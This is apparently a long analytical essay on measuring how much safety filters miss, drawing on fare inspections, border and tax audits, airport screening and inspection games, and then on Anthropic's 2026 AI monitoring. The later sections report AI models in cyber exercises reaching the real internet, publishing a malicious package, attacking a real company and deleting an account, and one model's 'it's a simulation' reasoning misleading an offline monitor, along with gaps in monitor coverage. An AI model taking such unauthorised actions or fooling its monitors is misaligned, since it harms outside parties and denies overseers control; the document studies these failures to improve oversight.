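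Random labelling is hard to notice, because the operator can deliver a message as usual and read a copy later. Physical checks are much easier to notice. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) discusses ticket inspections on Munich's public transport, where habitual fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors before a check begins.

Choosing people too early can also reveal who was selected. *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random* (2012) responds to a news report that anyone could read the bar code on an American boarding pass and learn whether the passenger would get a full or a limited check. It proposes rolling a pair of dice at the checkpoint instead. For any reserve, it is likewise better to draw the sample after items arrive and to treat reserved items like the others for as long as possible.

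### Inputs that deceive the judge

A disguise that defeats the filter may also fool the judge who labels the reserve. Suppose the judge can't recognise the 500 positives that switched to a new form. Among the other 500, the filter flags 400 and the judge finds the 100 misses. The estimated miss rate stays at 100/500, or 20%, while the true rate has risen to 60%. The only visible change is that the estimated number of positives has halved, which looks like a real decline.

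Correcting for the judge's known error rate doesn't help, because the operator measured that rate on older positives. Getting the true labels from someone the attacker can't easily fool helps more. For example, a cardholder can spot a payment they never made even when it looks normal to both the model and an analyst. Where no such person exists, the operator can take a few dozen items that the judge cleared and investigate them much more thoroughly than usual, but this will reveal only common disguises.

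### Misses that come from the same sender

Missed messages often arrive in batches from the same sender. If the operator reserves a random 1% of messages, the chance of including at least one from someone who sends 150 is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 78%, compared with 1% for someone who sends a single message. The estimated number of missed messages is still unbiased, but the operator mostly discovers prolific senders. To estimate the number of senders, an analyst has to weight each discovered sender by the inverse of their chance of discovery, which gives a weight of 1.3 to someone who sends 150 messages and 100 to someone who sends one.

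The miss rate also depends on whether you count messages or senders. Suppose one sender is responsible for 150 of the 200 misses, and the remaining 50 misses and the 800 flagged positives all come from different senders. The filter misses 20% of these messages but only 51 of the 851 senders, or 6%. If that one sender stops sending tomorrow, the miss rate for messages will also fall to about 6%. The error bars from today's sample don't account for that change because they describe only the messages that arrived today.

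An operator can instead draw senders at random and have the judge read everything they sent. The judge can then recognise a scheme whose individual messages look harmless, but the estimate has a larger chance error. If each sender is drawn with probability p and k is the number of misses from a sender, the typical error in the estimated total is √((1 − p)/p × Σk²), where the sum runs over senders. The table assumes a reserve of one in eight.

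| Who sent the 200 misses | Typical error when drawing messages | Typical error when drawing senders |
|---|---|---|
| 200 senders, one each | 37 | 37 |
| 20 senders, 10 each | 37 | 118 |
| One sender of 150 and 50 senders of one | 37 | 397 |

In the last case, seven out of eight draws leave out the prolific sender and give an estimate of about 50. The eighth includes that sender and gives about 1,250.

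The operator can reduce this error by giving high-volume senders a larger chance of selection, or by including all of them and reading a random sample of each one's messages. Both approaches use up labels on newsletters and other legitimate bulk mail, and both depend on knowing who the senders are. An attacker who spreads the same 150 messages over 150 accounts looks like 150 people, and sampling accounts is then no better than sampling messages.

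### Retrying until the bypass opens

A fraudster who can keep trying will eventually get a payment through the bypass, even if the model flags every attempt. If the bank releases 5% of flagged payments and makes a new draw at every attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 51% at the 14th attempt. An even chance takes 69 attempts if the release probability is 1%, and 693 if it is 1 in 1,000.

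Manapat's rule of one draw per checkout session only partly closes this gap, because a fraudster can start a new session to get a new draw. The bank can instead tie the draw to the card or account, so that each new draw requires a new card or account. Manapat says that stolen card numbers mostly sell for $5 to $20. If every failed attempt uses up a $10 card, getting a payment through a 5% bypass costs about $200 on average. Trying to get through the bypass is then profitable only if a released payment is worth more than $200 to the fraudster, which is another reason to cap the value of the payments the bank releases.

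Sampling accounts rather than payments concentrates the harm, because a released account can be used for fraud repeatedly. The bank could end the release at the first confirmed fraud, but then it should use the results to estimate how many fraudulent accounts its model catches, since it won't see the payments that would have followed.

### Random examinations at the US border

Customs officers face these problems because smugglers choose when and how to cross. GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001), a review by Congress's audit office, describes COMPEX, a programme the US Customs Service used in the 1990s to estimate what its officers were missing. Officers normally waved most travellers through after a few seconds and intensively inspected the few who aroused suspicion. Under COMPEX, they also intensively inspected a random sample of about 12,000 travellers a year at each port that handled more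 than a million.

For fiscal year 2000, Customs estimated that it caught 20.4% of serious violations at airports and 15.3% at land borders, which implies miss rates of about 80% and 85%. It also reported that targeted inspections were 15.6 times as effective as random ones at airports and 12.6 times as effective at land borders. If "effective" means violations found per inspection, these figures imply that officers intensively inspected only between 1 and 2% of travellers, so most violators passed even though officers chose well whom to inspect.

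GAO visited two ports and doubted the estimates. At San Ysidro, on the Mexican border, COMPEX left out pedestrians and bus passengers, about a third of all travellers. At Los Angeles airport, an inspector monitoring two lines said he always picked travellers from the same one, so a smuggler who noticed could have avoided being picked by joining the other.

GAO also saw inspectors at San Ysidro briefly look over a sampled vehicle, apparently without interviewing the occupants or running the required computer checks. Careless random examinations make an agency look better, because violations that nobody finds don't count as misses. If the random examinations at airports found only half of the violations, and the targeted ones found all of them, the true share caught was about 11%, not the estimated 20.4%.

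The immigration service's parallel programme, INTEX, was weaker. It sampled five travellers a day at a large port and one at a small port, and officials at San Ysidro said they skipped Sundays and holidays. In fiscal year 1999, ports carried out between 45% and 95% of their scheduled inspections. The agency later ended the programme.

The same kind of measure has remained in use as a performance target. In a 2019 report, GAO found that Customs and Border Protection, which had taken over the work at the border, reported what share of major violations in private vehicles it intercepted. Its target for 2015 to 2018 was lower than the rate it was already achieving.

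### Random audits that build the tax authority's score

The US tax authority, the IRS, uses random audits both to measure compliance and to build its filter. Its computers give each return a score, called DIF, that predicts how much an audit is likely to change the tax. According to GAO's *How the Internal Revenue Service Selects and Audits Individual Income Tax Returns*, the IRS developed the scoring scale by randomly sampling returns. The IRS describes DIF as an adaptation of a classification method and says the scores correlated well enough with later tax changes to be used to rank returns.

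Ordinary audits mostly cover returns with high scores, so a score built only on those audits would have few examples of the evasion that the previous version missed. Random audits can still find tax evaders who learn which deductions attract attention and switch to others, and the IRS can use the results in the next version of the score.

An agency also has to be able to convince the public that its sample was random. In July 2022 a news outlet questioned whether the IRS had picked people at random for its current programme, the National Research Program. The sample included James Comey and Andrew McCabe, two former heads of the FBI whom President Trump had attacked. In response, TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax, reviewed the selection process and reported on it in *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022). Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *TIGTA Finds IRS Audit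 Selection Process Flawed but Not Politically Motivated* (2022) puts the sample at more than 10,900 returns for the tax years 2017 and 2019. An agency that can rerun its draw from a saved random seed in front of an outsider can answer such a charge more easily than one that can only describe its procedure.

### Profiles and random searches at airports

Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argue in *Carnival Booth* that spending an agency's whole inspection budget on the people who look most suspicious can backfire, even if random checks find little per inspection. They examined CAPS, a system that American airports used to select passengers for intensive searches, partly by a secret profile and partly at random. Passengers could tell when the system had selected them, so a group could find out over several ordinary flights which of its members the profile ignored.

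Chakrabarti and Strauss assume that an intensive search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and the standard check 25%. The chance of capture is then

0.25 + 0.5 × chance of an intensive search.

They compare an airport that searches 8% of passengers at random with one that searches 6% by profile and 2% at random. The table adds two cases to theirs. In the first, attackers haven't tested the system, and the profile flags 40% of them. In the second, attackers can also predict the random selections.

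| System and attacker | Chance of an intensive search | Chance of capture |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection only | 8% | 29% |
| Profile, attacker hasn't tested it | 42% | 46% |
| Profile, attacker knows it ignores him | 2% | 26% |
| The same, and he can predict the random draw | 0% | 25% |

In a computer simulation, a group that waited for four unflagged flights did better against the profile than against random selection. The profile was useless against a group that waited for six. Assuming a more accurate profile barely changed this result.

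They go too far in concluding that any system of this kind is "bound to be less secure" than random selection. They chose the detection rates themselves, and they assume that the profile stays the same and that testing it carries no risk. Even under these assumptions, the well-prepared attacker gains only three percentage points, while in the added example the profile raises the chance of catching an unprepared one by 17 points. An airport that faces both kinds might reasonably keep the profile. But only the random share can still select an attacker who has learned to avoid the profile, so cutting it to make room for more profiling relies on attackers being unprepared.

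Their model also suggests that improving the standard check would be a better investment than either kind of selection. If that check caught 40% of attackers instead of 25%, the share caught by the random system overall would rise from 29% to almost 43%, because most passengers get only the standard check.

### Average and worst-case miss rates

A random reserve measures the average miss rate over the positives that people sent. In the earlier example, the filter misses 4% of crude positives and 36% of disguised ones, so with 500 of each the average is 20%. If everyone switched to the disguised form, the average would rise to 36%. If a third form existed that the filter never flags, the average could rise to 100%. The worst-case miss rate is the highest of these figures, and the average moves towards it as attackers learn which forms the filter misses.

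No reserve, however large, can measure the miss rate for a form that nobody has used yet. To estimate the worst case, the operator has to ask skilled people to try to get past the filter, or create many kinds of positives and see which ones pass. These tests give a lower bound on the worst-case miss rate, because a cleverer attacker might do better. Only the reserve can show how common each form is.

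The average is the right figure when harm adds up over many items. A bank needs it to forecast next month's fraud losses, a platform needs it to report how much abuse its users see, and either can use it to choose between two versions of a filter. The worst case matters more when a single miss could be a disaster and the attacker can prepare. An airport that catches 99% of the weapons people carry by mistake may still be easy for a bomber to get through. Between these extremes, the choice depends on how easily attackers can learn what the filter misses. If anyone can test a spam filter by writing to their own account, last month's average is probably a poor guide to how much spam a determined sender will get past it.

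### What inspection games add

A filter with a high miss rate may still be useful if the threat of inspection stops people from breaking the rules. Game theorists have studied this effect since the 1960s, at first for arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, from disarmament to auditing and environmental protection. It treats an inspection as an extension of a statistical test, in which the party being inspected chooses its behaviour to suit its own interests.

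Avenhaus's Munich example is the simplest. Let f be the fare, b the fine and e the cost of checking one passenger. Someone who never pays expects to lose b times the chance of a check, so dodging stops being worthwhile when that chance reaches f/b, which is 5% for a €3 fare and a €60 fine. The transport company has no reason to do more or fewer checks when the share of dodgers is e/b, because the fines then equal the cost of checking. If a check costs €1.50, that share is 2.5%.

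At this equilibrium, 97.5% of passengers pay, but the system looks ineffective if judged by its miss rate, because 95% of dodgers escape on any given trip. Customs' 80% miss rate at airports is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people would have smuggled if there were no checks.

An inspector can do better by announcing the chance of a check and keeping to it, which game theorists call inspector leadership. In the Munich example, a credible promise to check slightly more than 5% of passengers would make paying the cheaper choice for everyone. Announcing the rate doesn't help people evade checks as long as nobody can predict who will be checked next. The border agency CBP told travellers on its website that they might be selected for a COMPEX examination, which is roughly this kind of announcement, although it didn't state the odds.

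The same reasoning gives a target for the worst-case miss rate. In Avenhaus's model of an arms treaty, a state gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one. It complies if the chance of missing a violation is less than b/(b + d). If the gain is four times the penalty, the miss rate has to be below 20%. The violation the state would actually choose has to meet that limit, so an average below 20% over past violations wouldn't be enough.

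Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studies an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period, and a violator who can see each one happen. In a game with one inspection in four weeks, where the violator gains 1 by succeeding and loses 1 if caught, the inspector's best plan is to pick one week at random, with probability 1/5 for each of the first three weeks and 2/5 for the last. A violator who acts in the first week then gains 0.6 on average, as does one who waits until the inspection is over and does nothing if it hasn't happened before the last week. If the inspector instead decided independently each week whether to inspect, with probability 1/4, the average number of inspections would be the same, but a violation in any week would gain only 0.5 on average.

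A fixed daily quota helps an adversary who can count the examinations. Customs' sample of 12,000 travellers a year comes to about 33 a day at each large port. If officers stopped at the 33rd, anyone who saw them stop would know that there would be no more random examinations until morning. Selecting each traveller independently avoids this, but the daily number would then vary, and the port would have to staff for days with 40 or more examinations as well as days with 25.

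## Miss rates in the safety monitoring of AI systems

AI developers filter for people who want a model's help with something like a biological weapon, and for models that do harm on their own initiative. Some filters block a request or an action as it happens. Others, called offline monitors, check transcripts (the records of what people and models wrote and did) afterwards and pass suspicious ones to a person.

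In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published detailed figures on both kinds of danger. They include results from a scan of hundreds of millions of transcripts, but very few independent labels for the transcripts the scan did not flag, so they are much weaker evidence about misses than the size of the scan suggests.

### Four incidents and two scans

In a September assessment, Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises, in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve secret text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a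 real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, and deleted a user's account.

The company found three of the incidents in July, when it searched about 141,000 transcripts from runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, the search began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and the earliest of the three incidents had by then gone unnoticed for about three months.

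In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI systems, staff found another set with internet access. It contained the fourth incident, from January. The July search had apparently never covered these transcripts, so it would have missed the incident however accurate it was. A random check of the 141,000 transcripts wouldn't have revealed it either. Lawyers make the same mistake when they discard old documents before drawing their sample.

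Anthropic then cast a much wider net, which took in training runs and evaluations that had nothing to do with cybersecurity:

| | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses | 481 million |
| Escalated to a second stage, in which Claude reviewed them | 9.2 million (1.9%) |
| Not escalated | About 472 million |

This scan found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity". Only severe incidents count as positives here, so the result doesn't cover milder ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that models had used misconfigurations in the company's internal test environments, without compromising any outside system.

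### What finding four out of four establishes

If a scan misses a share m of all incidents, its chance of finding all four of a given set is (1 − m)⁴. The largest m that keeps this chance at 5% or more is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 0.53.

A scan that misses up to about 53% of incidents could still have found these four. That limit is calculated as if the four were independent tests, which they weren't, because all four came from exercises built by the same partner and one model got out by the same route as another had. But the Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four separate runs, so the incidents could arguably be counted as seven tests.

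| What counts as one test | Tests passed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each run, if the scan found them all | 7 | 35% |
| Each incident | 4 | 53% |
| The partner's exercises as a whole | 1 | 95% |

The bottom row seems to give the most accurate estimate of how well the scan would find a different sort of incident, such as one in a training run with a different layout and kind of task.

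The scan's designers also knew about all four incidents beforehand. If an early version had missed one, they would presumably have changed it until it caught all four. The result is therefore a useful check that the software worked, but nearly worthless as an estimate of recall, for the same reason that lawyers can't certify a classifier with the documents they used to improve it.

The earlier work and the wide scan found the same four incidents, so the capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 4 × 4/4 = 4. This estimate excludes any incidents that neither search could have found, no matter how many there are.

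The evidence about the July search is slightly better, because staff came across the fourth incident while doing something else. The search found three of the four incidents known today, so it missed at least a quarter. With one miss in four, the exact 95% interval for the miss rate is 0.6% to 81%.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026, on several models and with internet access deliberately switched on. In ten of those runs, or 8%, models took unauthorised actions against real targets, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a long document that Anthropic published that month. The three incidents in Anthropic's July search came from six of 141,000 runs, or about 1 in 24,000. Most of this difference is probably real, because the Institute's figure is for a single challenge and many of the 141,000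 runs may never have used a connection or had any reason to look for one. But without labels on a random sample, nobody can say how much of the difference comes from runs that the search overlooked.

### Sampling the transcripts that weren't escalated

Anthropic's description of the wide scan doesn't mention anyone reading a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside. Such a sample would have been a poor way to look for more incidents. If someone read 10,000 of them and found nothing, the rule of three would still allow about 142,000 incidents. A million clean transcripts would allow about 1,400. To have a 95% chance of including even one of four hidden incidents, the company would have to review about 53% of the pile, or 249 million transcripts. (The 53% is the same number as before because the calculation is the same.)

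A random sample could serve the more modest purpose of testing the first stage, which looks for internet access, something much more common than a severe incident. The scan depends on the assumption that transcripts without visible signs of internet access can be set aside. If 100,000 of the 472 million did involve a live connection, a random sample of 50,000 would include about 11 of them, enough to show that the assumption was wrong.

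The judge would need a source other than the transcript, because the first stage has already examined the transcript. Network logs, which record the connections a machine makes, would work if they still exist, although the outside partner may hold some of the logs for these exercises. In its letter, the congressman's office refers to its earlier question about "non-transcript evidence" and complains that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

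The company could also divide the transcripts by source and check some groups much more heavily than others. All the known incidents came from one partner's exercises, so it would make sense for people or a second model to review every transcript from that partner, a large share of those from other cybersecurity runs, and a small share of the rest.

METR may be able to do some of this. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two can extend it. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on the incidents by early November 2026, and two other pieces of its work on Anthropic from that autumn are easy to mistake for them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"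 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and say it is based on that document alone. METR's report of 5 November examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and is separate from the probe into the hacking incidents (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026).

### Replaying monitors on known incidents

Anthropic had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards for the exercises, as is standard when testing what a model can do. It later ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of the three incidents it had studied in depth, to see which monitors would have raised an alarm. The table gives the share of the model's turns or actions that each monitor flagged.

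| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, which stop users from getting help with attacks | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode, which denies dangerous actions in a coding product | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards | About 1% | About 50% | Caught it, no rate given |

The cyber classifiers missed none of the incidents, but this isn't very informative, because a filter that flags every exercise of this kind will catch every incident without distinguishing it from an ordinary run. When given the whole transcript, the classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (a few thousand words), probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. They also flagged many turns from before the models had reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in cybersecurity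 evaluations because they flag so much.

The auto-mode figures depend on whether you count actions or incidents. If each action had an independent 7% chance of being flagged, and a single flag ended the session, as it does with the cyber classifiers, a run would have a 97% chance of ending within 50 actions. A monitor that missed 93% of actions could therefore miss very few incidents. But auto mode only denies the flagged action and lets the model try something else, and Anthropic concludes that it would have reliably prevented harm in only two of the three cases. Readers can learn little from a published recall figure for an AI monitor unless they also know whether it counts actions or incidents and what happens after a flag.

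The offline monitor would probably have missed one of the three incidents. The exact interval for its miss rate is about 1% to 91%, which is too wide to be useful. The miss would have happened because Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning, and the monitor, itself a language model, treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. The monitor did catch the internal research model, but probably only because that model wrote about the harm it had done.

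The mistake that led the model into the attack also hid the attack from the monitor. A similar language model would probably make the same mistake when labelling a random reserve, so at least some of the sample needs a judge who examines the model's actions without first reading its explanation.

Anthropic has since built monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment, and says they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. The monitors were built in response to the incidents, so this is again a test on known cases.

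### Simulated incidents as test material

Three or four real incidents are too few to estimate a miss rate, so developers test their monitors mostly on synthetic attacks. Like other planted positives, these may not resemble real ones, and Anthropic's attempts to recreate the incidents show how hard it is to be sure that they do.

In a simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. A developer could therefore collect hundreds of positives quickly. But in every run where a model did severe harm, it had correctly said that the environment, or the people in it, were fake. Anthropic suspects that the simulation may have been revealed by details such as messages from supposed humans that read like a language model's writing. In the real Opus 4.7 incident, by contrast, the model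 recognised that it was attacking a real company and assumed that it had permission.

Transcripts from the simulation would contain many cases like the Mythos 5 incident and few or none like the Opus 4.7 one. In the replay figures, the offline monitor does far worse on the first kind, so tests on simulated runs might make its miss rate look higher than it is. A different monitor's miss rate could easily look too low instead. The developer can't fix this by measuring recall separately for each kind, because the simulation produces few or no cases of the second.

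A developer can also get positives by training a model to misbehave. When Anthropic recreated part of an attack that OpenAI's agents had made on the company Hugging Face, none of Anthropic's eight ordinary models carried it out. A variant deliberately trained on exploitable tasks did so in 38% of runs. Such runs can be used to test monitors, but an ordinary model might not carry out the attack in the same way or explain itself in the same words.

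### How much traffic the monitors see

A monitor can also miss things because nobody runs it on them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document that the blogger was reading, has an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of Claude. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, two offline monitors cover the following shares. (A scaffold is the software that lets a model act as an agent, for instance by running commands.)

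| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Monitor that reads only the model's output | |
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent scaffolds | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Monitor that reads the prompt as well | |
| Consequential actions from common coding scaffolds | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

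When a monitor checks only a small share of traffic, the sample goes to the monitor and not to an independent judge, so it doesn't serve as a random reserve. Sampling this way lowers the recall of the whole process without measuring it. If the monitor detects 80% of the harmful exchanges it checks, and it checks 0.2% of the traffic, the process catches 0.16% of all harmful exchanges.

The blogger says that the cyber incidents behind the report's higher estimate of risk all happened in the traffic that Anthropic samples at 0.2%. If the company sampled whole transcripts, the monitor would have had a 0.2% chance of checking any particular run. If it sampled single actions, the monitor would have checked about four of the nearly 1,900 actions in the Mythos 5 run. Its chance of flagging at least one would have been about 4% at the 1% flag rate from the replay, and about 85% at the 50% rate without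 the model's reasoning. A small random sample of actions can therefore still be useful for long runs like this one, provided that the monitor can detect the problem in the actions it checks.

A small share of the data is also enough to measure common behaviour, and Anthropic samples its training data for this purpose. To estimate how often models justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that a task was only simulated, it graded a sample of episodes from each family of tasks and weighted the results by family size. For certain computer-use tasks, the estimated rate was 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training, 0.14% late in its training, and 0.022% late in Mythos 5.1's training.

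The grader in that study was a language model, and a false-positive rate of 0.02% would produce almost all of the Mythos 5.1 figure. Anthropic warns readers to treat absolute rates from a single classifier with more caution than comparisons. The comparison is safer, but it assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on both models' episodes.

Some traffic has no chance of being selected. The blogger describes an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor automatically monitored, and who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. One of its sub-agents deleted many jobs, and the company found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check. Evaluations also had limited monitoring until the summer. Anthropic says that it monitored some high-risk ones in real time but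 generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward.

Researchers review very little of this traffic by hand, about 50 runs a week after a second automated stage has removed false alarms. These are all flagged runs, so the review measures precision. If the researchers gave 10 of the 50 places to randomly chosen runs that the monitor had passed, they would read 520 of them in a year. Even if none was harmful, the harmful share of unflagged runs could still be as high as 0.6%. The sample would show whether the monitor was overlooking some common kind of misbehaviour, but it would be too small to be useful for incidents that happen four times in 481 million transcripts.

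A correct flag doesn't help if a reviewer dismisses it. Anthropic reports that human reviewers sometimes rejected correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Someone who measured only the automated stage would count those warnings as successes.

### The 133 million exchanges without a classifier

The other large case concerns people who might misuse a model. Anthropic runs classifiers that are meant to block help with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to figures from the risk report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).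 A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged.

In effect, this was an unplanned bypass of the whole stream. If the record had stayed on, this would at least have been shadow scoring, and the company could have compared eleven months of verdicts with what the contractors actually did. Without that record, Anthropic had to have another model, Claude Sonnet 5, go through every human turn in the transcripts from the period and flag harmful biological content.

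| Transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| From deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming) | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| All others | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The 62 transcripts deserve the most weight because nobody had an innocent explanation for them beforehand, and because the staff read all of them, which leaves no sampling error. The random sample of 30 is a test of whether the red-teaming label can be trusted. Nothing in that sample was concerning, but up to about 34 of the 378 could still be real misuse.

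All of this concerns flagged transcripts. The Next Web doesn't mention anyone reading exchanges that Sonnet 5 had passed, or estimating how many harmful ones it would miss. The review therefore supports the claim that the flagged conversations were mostly innocent, but the claim that there was no serious misuse among the 133 million exchanges depends on Sonnet 5's recall. The blogger also says the review covered retained transcripts, so it would have left out any that the company hadn't kept.

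Anthropic could estimate that recall without labelling anything new, because some contractors were paid to ask for harmful material. If its records contained, say, 500 red-teaming transcripts about biological weapons, the 378 flagged ones would imply a recall of 76%, with a standard error of about 2 points. This would be better than no figure, but it would probably be an upper limit, because red-teamers may ask more bluntly than someone with a real plan would.

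A random sample of unflagged exchanges would again be weak evidence. If people read 10,000 and found nothing, there could still be about 40,000 harmful exchanges. The company argues that the gap did little harm, partly because building such a weapon would take sustained help over weeks and partly because the conversations were mostly short. But the average contractor took part in about 2,700 exchanges, so the length of a single conversation is a poor guide to how much help one person got. It would make more sense to sample contractors, because a reviewer who sees everything one person asked can judge this much better.

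That design also requires a lot of review, since a sample of 1,000 of the 50,000 contractors would include about 2.7 million exchanges. If none of the 1,000 had done anything alarming, up to about 150 of the others still might have. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of ten dangerous people, the company would have to examine about 13,000 contractors. For a danger this rare, sampling can only support an argument based mainly on other grounds, such as how hard the weapon is to build.

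Anthropic rated it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk. But it wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. That seems right to me, and the same reasoning applies to any filter, because a gap that lasted eleven months is stronger evidence about the company's chance of noticing gaps than about the harm this one did.

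### The harm of a deliberate bypass

A developer can measure a safety filter's misses without letting blocked requests through, because a judge with the right expertise can recognise a harmful request by reading it, as with spam. A bank can learn about its fraud model by letting a few blocked payments through, and can cap the loss at $500 each. A developer can't similarly cap the harm from instructions for a weapon, so it would be indefensible to let a random 1% of blocked requests through to find out what people would do with the answers.

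When an agent's action is blocked, a developer may want to know what would have happened next. Anthropic explored this by restarting its models from points in the incident transcripts while another model simulated the responses of outside systems. Such a replay harms no one, but the agent may behave differently because the responses are simulated.

The exercises behind the four incidents were a kind of bypass, since Anthropic had switched off its safeguards to see what the models could do. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the test environment, to contain the consequences. It now asks partners to verify that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, and to use a monitor that can stop the run. Anyone who suspends a filter to measure something needs the same precautions, and should count the chance that they fail among the risks of the measurement.

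### Privacy and the reading of conversations

Labelling a reserve means reading messages from people nobody suspects of anything. In the running example, a judge reads 124,000 unflagged items to find about 25 misses, so nearly everyone whose message is read has done nothing wrong. Reading flagged conversations is easier to justify because the flag gives some reason to look.

This objection is weak in the two cases above. The 481 million transcripts came mostly from Anthropic's own tests and training, and the contractors were paid to produce text for it. The objection matters much more for customers, some of whom have arrangements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data. For those customers, Anthropic has to take its sample before the data is discarded, as physicists do when a detector's trigger selects which data to keep.

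The blogger reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, mainly because some attacks consist of many requests that each look harmless. Customers who chose zero retention may not welcome the change. A developer that only wanted to measure misses could keep a random sample of conversations long enough to label them and delete the rest immediately. To catch attacks spread over many requests, however, it would have to sample whole accounts, which would intrude more on the customers selected.

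A language model can do most of the reading, so that people see only the conversations it flags and a small random sample of the others. Developers can also publish or share summaries instead of conversations. Before Anthropic gave outside partners grouped results about how people use Claude, its staff checked every group for anything that might compromise users' privacy. Summaries work for describing common uses, but a partner who sees only summaries can't check whether the model that wrote them missed something.

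Asking for consent solves the ethical problem but can bias the sample. For one study with METR, Anthropic sampled data from its coding product only from consumers who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. That is reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but it could make an estimated miss rate badly misleading, because people with something to hide are less likely to agree. Suppose that each item in the running example comes from a different sender, and that half of the senders of the 800 flagged positives have opted in, but only a tenth of the senders of the 200 misses. A complete review of the consenting users would find 400 flagged positives and 20 misses, for a miss rate of about 5% instead of 20%.
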